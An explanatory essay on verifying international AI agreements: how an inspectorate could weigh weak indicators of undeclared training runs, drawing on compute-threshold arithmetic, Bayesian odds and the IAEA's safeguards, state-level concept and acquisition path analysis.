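# Combining weak indicators of undeclared AI training into a case for inspection

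## What undeclared training is and why one sign rarely proves it

Researchers and advocacy groups have proposed international agreements that would forbid the largest AI training runs or require states to declare them. Undeclared training is a run that such an agreement forbids or requires a party to declare, but that someone carries out without declaring it. Detecting such runs requires an inspectorate, a body that gathers evidence and can request or carry out inspections. The inspectorate will seldom obtain evidence as direct as training logs, so it will have to rely on indicators. These are observations that are more likely if undeclared training took place than if it did not, such as a model that is better than anyone expected or a shipment of chips that nobody can account for. Lawful activity can also produce these indicators, so the inspectorate has to judge how strong several of them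 are together and whether they justify asking for access.

### Training runs and compute thresholds

A training run turns a blank AI model into a working one by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A large modern system has hundreds of billions or trillions of them. Software feeds the model a batch of examples, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this with new batches for weeks. Nearly all of the work is arithmetic, so the natural measure of a run's size is its total number of FLOP, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts two openly downloadable models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 4 x 10^24 and 5 x 10^24 FLOP.

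A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a rule applies. Such a rule is useful because a developer knows roughly how large a run will be before starting it, whereas nobody can measure a model's capabilities until the model exists. Large runs also need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors may be able to find. But algorithms and training data improve, so the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model each year, and increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold.

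*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026), a study from the Existential Risk Observatory, reviews eight proposals for international agreements or ways to verify them. Four name thresholds: the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025); Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* (2025); and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025).

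| Proposal | Forbidden above (total FLOP) | Licensed or monitored above (total FLOP) | Forbidden speed (FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | none given |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 |

The strict limits differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues chose the low end because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and they think setting the limit too high is far worse than setting it too low. Their limit would forbid a new training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's. They also propose a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, the further training of an existing model, and would require any cluster of more than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) to be kept in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about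 $500,000 in 2025.

### How long a run takes

Suppose that one H100 delivers 4 x 10^14 useful FLOP per second. This is an assumption. "Useful" leaves out the time a chip spends waiting for data or for other chips, and real clusters vary. Ten thousand such chips then deliver

10,000 x 4 x 10^14 = 4 x 10^18 FLOP per second,

and a run of 10^25 FLOP takes

10^25 / (4 x 10^18) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

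If the chips do half as well, the run takes 58 days. The same cluster reaches the strict limit of Scher and colleagues in just under three days, but 10^27 FLOP would take it almost eight years, so a developer who wanted to finish sooner would need a far larger one. The limits on speed in the table determine how much time an inspectorate has. A cluster running at Aguirre's limit needs 116 days to reach 10^27 FLOP, and one running at the limit of Miotti and colleagues needs more than three years.

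A twenty-nine-day training run can end before much of the evidence for it is available. Customs authorities publish trade figures after a delay, an analyst may need several satellite passes to be sure of what a building is, and an insider may take months to decide to talk. The developer releases the model, if at all, only after the run is over. By the time an inspectorate has assembled its case, the chips may be in use for lawful work such as inference, which means running a finished model for its users.

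The site is not very large either. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, 10,000 H100-equivalents (each equal to the computing power of one H100 chip) draw about 10 megawatts and fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. They judge that outside observers could find most sites of this size if nobody tried to hide them, but that smaller sites are much harder to detect. Even after finding a data centre, observers would still need to work out what its chips were doing at a given time. Much of the difficulty lies there, because training and inference use the same hardware.

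### What agreements exist

None of these thresholds binds any state. At the end of November 2026, no treaty in force required a government to declare a training run to an international inspectorate, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their draft does not yet exist.

The Council of Europe's framework convention, the first binding treaty on AI, opened for signature in September 2024. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. To take effect, it needs five ratifications, three of them from Council members. By September 2026 only the European Union had deposited one, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian account of why the convention has stalled.

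The United States and China have taken limited steps to cooperate on AI. In September 2026 they agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for AI incidents; ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected them to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). President Trump also announced "joint guardrails"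 with Xi Jinping, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details on what they would contain or when they would be negotiated.

An incident channel differs from a declaration rule because governments use it after something has gone wrong, and a secret training run can succeed without causing an incident. Even the channel requires groundwork that a declaration rule would also need. Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents to it.

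In September 2026, company executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes it as focused mainly on self-regulation, and company promises don't bind states. At a summit in Barbados in November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to begin discussing a framework for managing AI risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. An inspectorate for training runs is therefore still hypothetical, and any worked example of its reasoning has to be invented.

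### Prior, likelihood ratio and posterior

The reasoning is old and applies to ordinary life. Suppose someone gets up, sees that the pavement is wet, and wonders whether it rained in the night. In their town it rains on 20 nights out of 100. The pavement is wet after 90 out of 100 rainy nights, and after 15 out of 100 dry ones because the street-cleaning lorry has been past.

Out of 100 nights, 20 are rainy, and 18 of those leave the pavement wet. The other 80 are dry, but 12 of those also leave it wet. Rain came before 18 of the 30 wet mornings, so the probability of rain given a wet pavement is 60%.

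Three terms describe what happened. The prior probability is the probability before one counts the sign: here 20%. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the sign if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false: here 0.90 / 0.15 = 6. The posterior probability is the probability after one has counted the sign: 60%. The rule that connects them is simplest in odds, the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not:

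posterior odds = prior odds x likelihood ratio.

Prior odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25, times 6 give 1.5, and odds of 1.5 are a probability of 60%.

If the same pavement and lorry were in a desert town where it rains on two nights in 100, the likelihood ratio would still be 6, because the sign is the same. But the posterior probability of rain would be only about 11%, so a sign that would convince most people in the first town would leave rain unlikely here.

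Undeclared training runs are probably rare, while large computing sites are common. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, and note that the count is likely too low. If one of those sites had hosted an undeclared run, a large power draw alone would point to hundreds of lawful sites as well as the one responsible.

The person at the window can count wet mornings, but the inspectorate has no record of past violations of a training agreement, because no such agreement has existed. Both the prior and the likelihood ratios must therefore come from argument and from comparison with other fields. These numbers can still be useful, since a colleague can see exactly which one to dispute.

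### An invented case

A state has joined an agreement that requires it to declare every training run above 10^25 FLOP, and it has declared none. The inspectorate then receives five indicators, each of which has at least one benign explanation (a lawful activity that would produce the same observation).

A laboratory might release a model that is surprisingly strong for a state with no declared training runs. It may have trained the model in secret, using more than 10^25 FLOP. But it may instead have found better algorithms or data and stayed under that threshold. It may also have started from another developer's published model or trained a small model on the answers of a stronger one (distillation), either of which can save a great deal of computation.

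A site in the same state draws a steady 12 megawatts, enough to run the 10,000 chips in the 29-day calculation with some left for cooling. But a data centre serving finished models to customers around the clock draws the same steady power. Cryptocurrency mines also run constantly at full power, as do some refrigerated warehouses and factories with continuous processes. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the US Energy Information Administration identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, some drawing up to 500 megawatts.

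Satellite images of the site show heavy cooling equipment, which is unusual on a small building. Among US commercial buildings, 43% of those above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of the rest. An analyst who sees cooling towers beside a small building therefore has some reason to suspect that it holds computers, though an industrial process that gives off a lot of heat would need similar equipment. Even if the building does hold computers, the cooling doesn't show whether they are training a model or answering customers' questions, because both uses turn electricity into heat.

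Trade records show imports of AI chips that the inspectorate cannot match to any known owner or declared facility. A hidden cluster would leave this kind of gap, but so would a reseller with unsold stock, a small cloud company that nobody has catalogued, or a customs clerk who entered the wrong code. Such gaps are currently normal. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller firms and unknown owners.

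The last of the five indicators, an insider's report of a secret run, is the only one directly about training. But the insider may be lying or may have a quarrel with an employer. An honest insider can also be mistaken. An engineer who sees only one part of a project might mistake a run of 10^24 FLOP, which the state need not declare, for one ten times the size, or might assume that a secretive company is guilty when it is only hiding a product from its competitors.

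A single commercial data centre that does no undeclared training would explain the electricity use, the cooling plant and the imports. It would not explain the insider's report, and it would explain the model only if the laboratory had found a way to build it with less computing power.

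## How the IAEA judges a state as a whole

The closest existing model for weighing such indicators together comes from nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs checks, called safeguards, to verify that states do not turn civilian uranium and plutonium into weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, every member except the recognised nuclear-weapon states must accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. Since the 1990s the IAEA has also tried to find out whether states have undeclared material or plants, and an inspectorate for AI training would face the same problem.

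### Why checking declared facilities failed in Iraq

A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard agreement under the treaty, tells the IAEA what nuclear material it holds and where. Until 1991 inspectors spent most of their effort checking those declarations, one facility at a time. They measured the material, compared it with the operator's records and looked for the loss of a "significant quantity". That is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for one bomb.

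Inspectors can use this method to find a gap in a declared store, but not to find an undeclared store. The non-proliferation researcher Noah Mayhew recounts in *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today* (2020) that each year from 1979 to 1990, the IAEA publicly reported no sign that anyone had diverted a significant amount of the material under its safeguards. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors working under a UN Security Council resolution uncovered a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, which had a safeguards agreement in force. Iraq had worked on enriching uranium with electromagnets, centrifuges, lasers and chemical processes, and had separated plutonium on a laboratory scale. Mayhew cites an estimate that Iraq could have built a weapon by autumn 1993.

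The IAEA already had the legal right to look further, because its agreements cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, declared or not, but it lacked a way to use that right. The agreements named one explicit procedure for doing so, the special inspection, which the IAEA had formally invoked only three times before 1992, always at declared locations. Mayhew quotes the safeguards specialist Valery Bytchkov, who compared the right to a sleeping genie that the discovery in Iraq woke up.

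In February 1992 the Board of Governors, the 35-state body that oversees the IAEA, affirmed that safeguards extend to undeclared material. The IAEA now asks whether a state's declaration is correct (its contents are accurate) and complete (it leaves nothing out). Inspectors can test correctness at the declared sites, but they need evidence about the rest of the country to judge completeness.

### From the Additional Protocol to the state-level concept

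At the end of 1993 the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2. Its existing agreements with states allowed some of the new measures, including satellite imagery and environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth and a laboratory examines the particles collected. Other measures needed further legal authority. In May 1997 the Board approved a model text for the Additional Protocol, a second agreement that a state can add to its existing one.

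The protocol gives the IAEA much more information and access. A state that adopts it reports on its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, on related research even if it uses no nuclear material, and on its manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site at short notice, and they can take samples outside declared locations when the IAEA considers this necessary.

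With this information the IAEA could begin to judge a state's activities together. Its staff wrote the first evaluation report on a whole state in 1995, and its annual safeguards report for 2004 introduced the name "state-level concept" for the approach. The IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013) contrasts this with the older practice, in which fixed criteria set how often and how intensively the IAEA inspected each type of facility and gave little weight to anything else in the country. Under the state-level concept, staff first work out the routes by which a particular state could obtain material for a weapon, then choose the checks most likely to reveal them.

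### The yearly evaluation

For every state with a safeguards agreement, the IAEA has a state evaluation group of specialists led by a country officer. The group works year-round with three kinds of information, which the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) describes in detail.

Most of the information comes from states themselves. When the IAEA wrote the document, it was receiving about 700,000 entries in nuclear accounting reports and about 2,100 declarations under Additional Protocols each year. The next largest part comes from the IAEA's own work, which includes inspectors' measurements, seals, surveillance cameras and laboratory results from samples. For the rest, staff read scientific papers, patents, trade journals and company websites, study trade data, and buy satellite images from about 20 commercial suppliers.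 They also receive third-party information, which a government, organisation or individual volunteers about another state. Some of this concerns attempts to buy nuclear equipment, including about 150 reports a year of purchase enquiries that suppliers refused, and some comes from national intelligence.

The group then looks for contradictions. If one state reports sending uranium abroad, the receiving state should report its arrival. If two states do nuclear research together, both should declare it. Staff also compare a state's reported stock of depleted uranium with a database of radiotherapy centres, because some radiotherapy machines contain depleted uranium as shielding. These comparisons are useful because the state under evaluation does not control both records. To hide a shipment it received, for example, it would need the sender to falsify a report as well.

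Physical evidence can also contradict a declaration. A satellite image may show a building missing from the state's site map, or particles on a swipe sample may not fit the processes the state declared at that site. With a sample, staff first check for a wrong label, a laboratory error or contamination. If the discrepancy remains, the IAEA asks the state to explain it. Depending on the answer, the IAEA may inspect a facility or use its access under the Additional Protocol.

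The group records its findings in a state evaluation report, which passes through a divisional review, a director, a departmental committee and a separate quality check. The committee recommends a conclusion to the Director General, who reports on all states to the Board once a year.

### What the broader conclusion means

The most favourable result a state can receive is the "broader conclusion" that all its nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. The IAEA draws this conclusion only for states with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, and only after completing its evaluation and finding no indication of diverted material or undeclared activity. For other states with comprehensive agreements, it normally concludes only that declared material remained in peaceful activities.

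According to the EU's June statement to the Board (EU, 2026), the IAEA's broader conclusion for 2025 covered 75 states, and the agency was still evaluating another 63 that had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. The total was also 75 in 2024, when the IAEA drew the conclusion for Morocco for the first time. That year, 182 states had comprehensive agreements but only 137 of them also had Additional Protocols, so the other 45 could not qualify, regardless of how they used their nuclear material.

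The lack of a broader conclusion is therefore not a finding that a state violated its obligations. Ukraine again did not receive the conclusion for 2025, because conditions outside its control kept inspectors from verifying some of its declared material. The EU noted that the IAEA had nevertheless found nothing there that raised a proliferation concern. In Iran, which was not cooperating, the IAEA could draw no conclusion about material previously declared at several facilities. It also draws no conclusion for states that still have an old form of the small quantities protocol, a simplified arrangement for states with little nuclear material. The IAEA explains that the old text suspends both the state's duty to submit an initial report and the inspectors' right to verify it.

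The IAEA withholds judgement in these cases because finding nothing is strong evidence only if the search was thorough. Suppose a state has a 10% prior probability of running a secret programme, and inspectors would find signs of such a programme 90% of the time and never raise a false concern about an innocent state. The probability of finding nothing is then 0.10 if the programme exists and 1 if it does not, so the likelihood ratio is 0.1 and the posterior probability falls to about 1%. If inspectors would find signs only 20% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 and the posterior is still about 8%.

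The example is invented, but 90% and 20% are the highest and lowest detection probabilities that the IAEA uses when it plans inspections of declared material. For undeclared activities, the IAEA said in 2014 that it sets out the required effort only "in more general terms", so nobody outside the agency can calculate how much a broader conclusion should lower their suspicion. The IAEA promises credible assurance and accepts that absolute assurance is impossible.

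### State-specific factors and the dispute over them

The IAEA adjusts its work in each state according to six state-specific factors: the type of agreement and the IAEA's latest conclusion; the state's nuclear industry and technical abilities; the quality of its national accounting system; the measures inspectors can use there, such as remote monitoring; the state's cooperation; and the IAEA's experience in the country.

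A state with a good IAEA assessment can expect fewer inspections for the amount of nuclear material it has. In 2014 the IAEA had tailored plans for 53 states, all of which had received the broader conclusion. These states held 75% of the nuclear material under safeguards but accounted for only about half of the safeguards budget. Another 55 states, which had comprehensive agreements without Additional Protocols, held 2% of the material but accounted for more than 20% of the budget.

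In 2012 some member states, with Russia among the leading critics, complained openly about the state-level concept and about how IAEA officials had explained it. They feared that the factors would let officials bring political judgements into technical work. For example, officials might treat a government that contested a request for access as uncooperative because of its allies. The critics also objected to using "all" relevant information, because this would include unverified claims from foreign intelligence services. The mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons in 2002 had given states reason to worry about such claims.

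The IAEA replied in two reports to the Board, in 2013 and 2014. It wrote that the factors rest on facts and exclude political considerations, that analysing the routes open to a state involves no judgement about the state's intentions, and that the concept would give inspectors no new rights. In 2014, after six technical meetings with member states, it described its list of six factors as exhaustive, so officials could not add others later. It also defined cooperation by things a state can check, such as whether reports arrive on time and whether inspectors receive visas and can take samples.

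The IAEA conceded more about intelligence, acknowledging that it had investigated some third-party information and found it not credible. It promised to review all such information before using it, to raise any resulting concern with the state first, and to keep the Board informed about its use. It also accepted that individual analysts can be biased, and offered structured methods and several layers of review as the remedy.

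These commitments limit the danger of political judgement, but states have to take much of the result on trust. The detailed plan for each state is an internal document, and the IAEA discusses only the relevant parts with the government concerned. The IAEA also stressed that third-party information is a very small part of what it receives. That is true by volume, but a state that hides a plant will leave it out of its accounting reports, so one tip about undeclared activity can matter more than the thousands of entries in those reports. In 1992 American satellite images pointed to a waste store that North Korea had not declared, and the IAEA asked to inspect it the next year.

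Mayhew found that the concept was still being debated in 2020, though the EU supports it. The complaint about politics behind that debate came up again in a different case in September 2026, when 23 of the Board's 35 members voted to refer Iran's nuclear programme to the UN Security Council. China, Russia and Iran accused the IAEA of politicising a technical question, according to LB.ua's *США провели через МАГАТЕ резолюцію щодо ядерної програми Ірану* (2026), a Ukrainian account based on Bloomberg's reporting.

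### What carries over to AI

An AI inspectorate could copy much of the procedure. It could assign each state a permanent team to compare the state's declarations with other parties' records. If an exporter reports selling 10,000 chips to a company abroad, the importing state should be able to name the data centre that houses them, just as two states' reports of one uranium shipment should agree. In the invented case, the inspectorate could ask the state about the unmatched chips and the surprisingly strong model before accusing it of anything. Like the IAEA, it could also decline to draw a conclusion when it has seen too little.

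The IAEA's method of accounting is harder to copy for AI training. Uranium and plutonium have mass, so if someone removes 8 kilograms of plutonium from a store, the inventory will be 8 kilograms short. Processing them also scatters particles that a swipe sample can detect long after the work has stopped. A training run uses electricity and chip time, but it leaves no shortfall in an inventory. Its product is a file that the developer can copy and move, and any logs are on computers that the operator controls and can wipe. Unless the developer releases the model or someone discloses the run, it may leave no trace outside the data centre.

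Chips are the nearest equivalent to nuclear material, because an inspectorate can count them and track their sale. But all 10,000 chips in the 29-day calculation could carry out an undeclared run in a declared data centre, with every serial number on file. The IAEA faces a similar problem when a state misuses a declared facility to produce undeclared material, but it is milder because inspectors can look for the physical material.

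The inspectorate would also have less time. Under its standard criteria, the IAEA aims to detect within one month a sudden diversion of the most sensitive material, which is plutonium and highly enriched uranium that has not been irradiated in a reactor. A 29-day training run that began the day after a monthly visit could finish before the next visit.

An AI inspectorate that found nothing would therefore learn less than the IAEA does when it finds nothing, unless the inspectorate could look inside data centres. It would also start without an archive of accounting reports to check suspicions against. The IAEA uses satellite images, trade data and tips from other governments to supplement its own records, but these sources could make up most of the case for an AI inspection. Tips from foreign intelligence services would then matter more than they do at the IAEA, where Russia and others have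 already objected to them.

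## Listing the routes to an undeclared training run

Satellite images, trade data and tips are most useful to an inspectorate that has already worked out what a violation would involve. A state could train a forbidden model in a new building or in one that inspectors visit every month, and each choice would leave different evidence. The IAEA uses acquisition path analysis for this, the part of its state-level concept in which staff list and rank the technically plausible routes a state could take to obtain material for a weapon.

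### Dividing a route into steps

The method goes back to the 1980s, when IAEA staff worked out how someone could divert nuclear material from each type of facility. They turned the results into inspection criteria, but these listed the activities inspectors had to carry out without saying what each was for. As the IAEA (2014) admits, inspectors then concentrated on completing the list. The newer method divides each route into steps and sets a goal of detecting each step.

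The IAEA gives the example of a state that has declared a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor. The state could divert uranium from the plant, make it into targets in an undeclared workshop, irradiate them in the declared reactor to produce plutonium, and separate the plutonium at an undeclared site. The IAEA would have four detection goals, one for each step. Together they serve its three objectives in every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement: to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared facilities, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state.

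*The potential of open source information in supporting Acquisition Pathway Analysis*, by Renda, Kim and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes how analysts make such a list. They first collect what they know about a state's past, present and planned nuclear industry. They then draw the possible paths, assess whether the state has the skills and equipment for each step, and estimate how long each path would take. A path counts as technically plausible if the state could use it to obtain one significant quantity of weapons-usable material within five years.

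The IAEA now has software for this work. *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) explains that a state evaluation group uses the software to apply the agency's goals for covering each path. The software turns these goals into a performance target for detecting each step, and then into the minimum frequency and intensity of the checks.

### Ranking the paths and playing the game

Clemens Listner, Morton Canty, Irmgard Niemeyer, Gotthard Stein and colleagues, several of them at the German research centre Forschungszentrum Jülich, developed a mathematical version of the analysis. *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, by Listner, Canty and colleagues, represents a state's options as a network. Its points are forms of nuclear material, and its lines are the processes that turn one form into another. A line can stand for diversion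 from an existing facility, misuse of one, processing in a secret facility, or undeclared import. Analysts remove the lines that do not apply to a state. A state without an enrichment plant cannot misuse one, so they remove the line for misuse. They keep the line for secret enrichment in every state's network, because a state without a plant could still build one in secret.

Experts grade each line from 0 (very attractive to the state) to 3 (very unattractive) for technical difficulty, time and cost. The line's weight is the average of the three grades, and a path's length is the sum of its lines' weights. A program then lists every path to weapons-usable material from shortest to longest. It keeps the long ones because a state may prefer a harder route if inspectors are watching the easy ones.

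The averaging is crude. An extremely difficult step that is quick and cheap gets grades of 3, 0 and 0, so its weight is 1. A step with a grade of 1 in every category has the same weight, although many more states could manage it.

The last stage treats inspection as a game between the state and the inspectorate. The state can comply or choose a path, and the inspectorate chooses which steps to watch. For the state, a successful violation is the best outcome and a detected one is the worst. The inspectorate most wants compliance without a false alarm, and least wants a violation that it misses. The value of success on a path, *d*, is the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path in question, so *d* is 1 for the shortest path and 0.5 for one twice as long. If *b* is what detection costs the state and *β* is the probability that inspectors miss the violation, the state's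 expected payoff from cheating is

*d* x *β* - *b* x (1 - *β*).

Suppose *b* is 1 and there are no false alarms, so compliance is worth 0. Cheating on the shortest path then has a negative payoff only if inspectors would detect it more than 50% of the time. On the path twice as long, the threshold is 33%. An inspectorate can therefore spend less on unattractive paths, but it can't ignore them. False alarms raise both thresholds because they make compliance less rewarding.

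The program looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. It scores the result from 0% (the state cheats with no chance of detection) to 100% (the state almost surely complies and there are no false alarms). Analysts can search for the cheapest set of checks that reaches a given score. *Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA's State-Level Concept* (Niemeyer, Listner and colleagues, 2015) tests the method on a hypothetical state. *Acquisition Path Analysis Modeling Using the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (Stein, Rezniczek and colleagues, 2016) uses the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a case study. A test on a hypothetical state can show that the software produces a ranked list of paths, but not that real states choose the top-ranked ones.

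The game also needs a detection probability for every step. Inspectors can estimate these at declared facilities, but Listner and colleagues call the same estimate for secret facilities an "unsolved task". They offer four ways to attempt it:

- Analysts could assume that a full set of measures detects secret activity 90% of the time, as it does at declared facilities, and that half the measures would detect it 45% of the time. Nobody could check whether this is right.
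- They could count past successes and failures. Known violations are few, however, and a violation that nobody has discovered cannot enter the count.
- They could estimate the errors at each of five stages of information work, from planning to distributing the results. If each stage had a 10% chance of missing a violation, the whole process would miss 41% of them.
- They could use Bayes' rule, the odds calculation from the wet pavement, with the known indicators of each activity as evidence. This requires a prior probability for each state. Fairness suggests giving every state the same one, which, as Listner and colleagues concede, hardly reflects reality.

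An AI inspectorate would have no past cases to count and no detection rate from declared data centres to apply, so it would have to use the third or fourth method and state its assumptions.

### Why time estimates should not remove a route

The Joint Research Centre mainly criticizes the five-year test. Kim, Renda and Cojazzi (2016) reviewed the proposed methods and the historical evidence and concluded that estimates of completion time can be "fraught with uncertainty and subject to bias".

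The uncertainty is smallest when a state would use facilities it already has, because their equipment limits what it can do in the short run. A state that builds in secret can vary almost everything, including its budget, workforce and technical method. Renda and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, which would have taken nearly two decades in peacetime but finished in less than half that time because its managers worked faster and carried out steps in parallel. They also cite an academic study of American intelligence on foreign nuclear programmes, in which analysts underestimated some states by about five years, the same length as the test's limit. A capability that analysts place five years away may therefore already exist, and applying the test could remove the route a state is using from the list.

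Renda, Kim and Cojazzi (2015) recommend a sounder basis for judging plausibility, a formal treatment of each step's difficulty, and an assessment of the uncertainty in the information. Software alone would not keep expert bias out of the ranking. In the Jülich method, the program sorts the paths impartially, but experts still supply the grades.

These errors would matter even more for AI. A training run can take 29 days, so an estimate that could be wrong by years cannot rule out a state completing one this year. An AI inspectorate should keep every route on the list and use its ranking to decide how much effort to give each one.

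### Five routes for AI

Three routes follow from the IAEA's objectives. A developer could carry out an undeclared run in a declared data centre, just as a state could process undeclared uranium in a declared plant. Someone could divert declared chips from the site where they belong. Or a state could equip an undeclared data centre with chips that the inspectorate has never recorded.

Researchers on AI verification draw similar distinctions. Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish between stopping monitored sites from breaking the rules, making sure new chips reach monitored sites, and finding existing chips that are hidden. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates unaccounted-for use of known data centres from hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips.

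A developer could also rent computing power abroad. If the provider's state has joined the agreement, this is an undeclared run in a declared data centre, but outside the developer's country. If that state has not joined, the data centre may have no inspectors. Comprehensive nuclear agreements cover material that a state controls anywhere, including outside its territory, and an AI agreement would need a similar clause to cover rented chips. Few proposals deal with this problem. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, two require computing providers to check who their customers are, and one restricts cloud access for states outside the agreement.

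The fifth route is to build on an existing model. The closest nuclear parallel is importing enriched uranium, because most of the work is done before the state begins. Whether building on an existing model violates an agreement depends on its terms. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would forbid further training above 10^23 FLOP, and Miotti and colleagues' proposal would require a licence for changes that increase a model's capabilities. An agreement that limits only the FLOP of each new run would allow most such work.

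A violation can also combine routes. *Standardizing Acquisition Path Analysis*, a study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, includes combinations in its list of the ways a state might obtain nuclear material. An AI developer could likewise use diverted chips to continue training an existing model, and the evidence would be a mix of what each route produces.

### Ranking the AI routes

Nobody has published grades for these routes, but the Jülich method gives a rough order. To train a model in an undeclared data centre, a state has to obtain the chips, provide a building with power and cooling, and carry out the run. 10,000 H100s cost about $310 million at the 2025 price used in Scher and colleagues' estimate. An operator with a declared data centre of that size already has the chips and the building, so it only has to carry out the run. Renting also avoids having to buy the chips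 and construct the building.

A route with fewer steps also gives inspectors fewer chances to notice it. Under the Jülich method, the probability of missing a whole route is the product of the probabilities of missing each step. If inspectors had an independent 50% chance of noticing each step, they would miss one in eight runs in undeclared data centres, which take three steps (0.5 x 0.5 x 0.5), but half of the runs in declared ones, which take one. The 50% is invented and the steps may not be independent, but an undeclared run in a declared data centre is clearly both easier for the operator and harder to notice from outside.

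Inspectors have the advantage of knowing where a declared site is. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that continuous monitoring inside declared sites, with complete shutdown as a last resort, would be enough to prevent violations. They consider hidden sites the harder problem because these become more difficult to find as the number of chips needed for a violation falls. They also note that proposals give hidden sites less attention, and that the ones by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre contain no measure for finding them.

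Baker and colleagues are more cautious about declared sites. They describe devices that would record the data passing between chips or the chips' power use, so that inspectors could compare the total with what the operator reported. But they think operators could probably circumvent these devices until researchers have done much more work on them. Until then, an inspectorate that suspects a declared data centre will depend heavily on the centre's staff, through whistleblowing and interviews.

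### The signs each route should leave

A table by Renda and colleagues shows which open sources can help analysts assess each kind of nuclear step. Satellite images and trade data can help them assess undeclared facilities, but not diversion from declared ones. The table below shows which of the five indicators in the invented case can help assess each of the five AI routes. It assumes about 10,000 H100-equivalents, except for the last route, which may need far fewer.

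| Route | Surprisingly strong model | Large steady power draw | Heavy cooling equipment at an unexplained site | Gap in chip records | Insider's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared run in a declared data centre | If released | No new site | No | No | Possible |
| Diverted declared chips | If released | Yes, at a second site | Yes, at a second site | Yes, as a shortage at the declared site | Possible |
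| Undeclared data centre | If released | Yes | Yes | Yes, as chips without a known owner | Possible, including from builders and suppliers |
| Rented foreign computing | If released | Not in the developer's state | Not in the developer's state | No | Possible, including from the provider's staff |
| Building on an existing model | If released | Little or none | Little or none | Small or none | Possible, but fewer people may know |

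"Yes" means that the route should produce the sign, even if an inspectorate might not recognise it. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider it highly feasible to detect data centre construction by satellite, but unlikely that the images would distinguish AI data centres from others. Recognition also depends on a site's size. Koopmanschap and Barten report that sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents usually have the same kind of cooling equipment as hospitals and hotels.

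The last row differs most from the others because further training can use much less compute. At the speed assumed for the 29-day run, 10,000 chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in about seven hours, and 100 chips would take 29 days. A site with 100 chips draws about as much power as an ordinary mid-sized business, so electricity records and satellite images would be of little use in detecting this route.

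The first and last columns hardly distinguish between the routes, because a strong model or an insider's report can suggest that a run took place without showing where. The three columns in between can help locate it.

### Where to look, and what a missing sign means

The table helps an inspectorate choose its next check. Satellite images and electricity data are worth buying if it suspects an undeclared data centre. If it suspects diversion, it should count the chips at declared sites. For a run in a declared data centre, it needs records of what the chips were doing, and for rented computing, it needs the provider's customer records or evidence of payments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that intelligence agencies could use financial information to detect chip rentals. It also observes that data centres and chips are the only inputs to AI research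 with a notable physical footprint, so satellite images would show little of a route that needs no new data centres or chips.

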